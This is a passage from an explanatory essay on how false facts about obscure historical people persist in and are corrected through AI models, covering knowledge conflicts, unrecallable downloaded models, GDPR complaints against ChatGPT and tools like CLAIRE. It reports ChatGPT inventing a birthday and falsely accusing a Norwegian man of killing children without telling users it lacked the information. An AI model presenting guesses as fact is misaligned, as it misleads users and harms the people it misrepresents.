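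A clear, complete explanation is therefore more likely than a bare correction to change a model's answer, but so is a well-written falsehood. The same paper cites a test in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it could answer from its training fell from 89% to 34% when it was given plausible text that contradicted that training.

A partly corrected claim can produce several kinds of conflict at once. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a model and the text it receives, between two retrieved texts, and within the model, when different wordings of a question get different answers. The claim about the handbook could easily cause all three. The archive's page contradicts both the model and the blog post, and an imperfect edit leaves the model giving inconsistent answers to "What did she write?" and "Who wrote the 1871 moss handbook?"

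### Copies that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for everyone at once, but it can't replace copies that people have downloaded. If Meta published a corrected version of Llama 3, it couldn't change the copies already on other people's machines or the many models others have fine-tuned from the original. Such copies can stay in use for years. Baser and colleagues were still running GPT-2 XL in 2026, seven years after its release.

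An old copy of a model can still give a corrected answer if its user connects it to a search engine and the search finds the archivist's page. Without search, it will keep whatever errors it had when somebody downloaded it.

### The legal right to accurate data

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and gives living people the right to have false data about themselves corrected. In April 2024 Noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian activist Max Schrems, complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT's hallucinations broke these rules, as Fortune (2024) reported.

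Noyb's complaint concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024), OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date and told him it couldn't be corrected. If ChatGPT was guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, there may have been no stored date to correct. But OpenAI could have trained the model to decline the question, and Noyb complained partly that ChatGPT hadn't told users it lacked the information. Jobs & Hire's *ChatGPT Faces Another EU Privacy Complaint After Failing to Correct Misinformation* (2024) mentions a similar complaint from a security researcher in Poland.

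Noyb brought a much more serious case in March 2025. OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) records that ChatGPT had falsely accused a Norwegian man of killing children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped making the accusation, but Noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. The editing experiments make that concern reasonable. It is less clear whether the law requires a developer to remove information from a model that no longer produces it for ordinary users.

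Regulators have had trouble getting penalties upheld. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but a court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

The schoolteacher has none of these rights, because the GDPR doesn't cover the dead. Member states can make their own rules, but Denmark, for example, extends protection for only ten years after death, which is too short to cover a Victorian. Defamation law mostly excludes the dead too. In England and most of the United States, nobody can sue over a false statement about a dead person. Some countries make exceptions, and in Germany it can be a crime to disparage the memory of the dead, but falsely crediting a woman with a book about mosses doesn't disparage her. A living descendant could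 take legal action only over a false claim about themselves.

Anyone can still ask for a correction to the schoolteacher's record, including a relative, a local historian or a stranger who noticed the mistake, but publishers and AI developers are generally free to refuse. The archivist is in the best position to ask, because the archive can publish its evidence. A private letter wouldn't satisfy Wikipedia's rules, as people who tried to correct the date of the Casio watch discovered. If the archive put a dated page on its site with an image of the catalogue, editors could cite it and search engines could find it. The page would probably also be more persuasive than a self-published blog post like Charlie Savage's.

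### Using models to find contradictions

The handbook was corrected only because the archivist happened to check it. Models can search for errors more systematically. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAIRE, a tool that takes a statement from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. In one example, a table dated a French dukedom to 1492, but according to another passage, the first duke was born that year and received the title in 1515.

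The researchers used CLAIRE to check 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia for contradictions. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them, about 3.3% of the sample, contradicted another fact. That is a minimum, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. If the sample is representative, English Wikipedia contains tens of millions of facts that conflict with others.

Eight experienced editors also each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so editors working on ordinary articles would find fewer. About half of CLAIRE's flags in the random sample were false alarms, which is tolerable if a person checks each one but would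 do damage if software edited articles automatically.

This kind of search suits wrong dates. In a separate collection of contradictions from important Wikipedia articles, more than half involved numbers, and nearly a quarter of all the contradictions were numbers that differed by one. CLAIRE could catch the Ludlow claim if another Wikipedia article gave the schoolteacher's real birthplace, but it couldn't catch the handbook, because no other article mentions her books. A similar tool that searched digitized catalogues might catch the handbook if someone had scanned the right catalogue.

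### Reading documents that people couldn't

Models can also add evidence to the historical record. In fall 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at the security company SentinelOne, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter that Marmont, one of Napoleon's generals, had received in 1809. No one had fully read it since. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), Church supplied one blurry scan from a 1969 French Army journal, and the model transcribed the symbols and broke the code.

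Much larger collections may matter more for obscure figures. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that AI is helping people read the fragile scrolls from Herculaneum, 10 million pages of Hebrew and 14,600 pages of Latin from Notre Dame. Many of those pages presumably name people who appear in hardly any other document. A newly read tax list or letter could add a fourth source for someone who had only three, and a model could compare it with existing claims about that person.

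The historian Benjamin Breen thinks such work could now produce many advances, which he says wasn't true as recently as 2025. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026), he suggests choosing problems that experts have already identified, that have fully digitized sources, and whose solutions people can clearly prove or disprove. Ciphers are ideal for clear proof because a wrong key usually produces nonsense. A misread name in a parish register is harder to detect, because the sentence still makes sense if a model mistakes a faded surname for another common one. The mistake then becomes a new false fact unless somebody checks it against the image of the page.

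Reading more documents also won't settle a claim if the only document that could have settled it no longer exists, even as a blurry copy in an old journal. If the publisher's catalogue had burned, a model might make a thousand letters from the schoolteacher's county readable without finding any evidence for or against the handbook.
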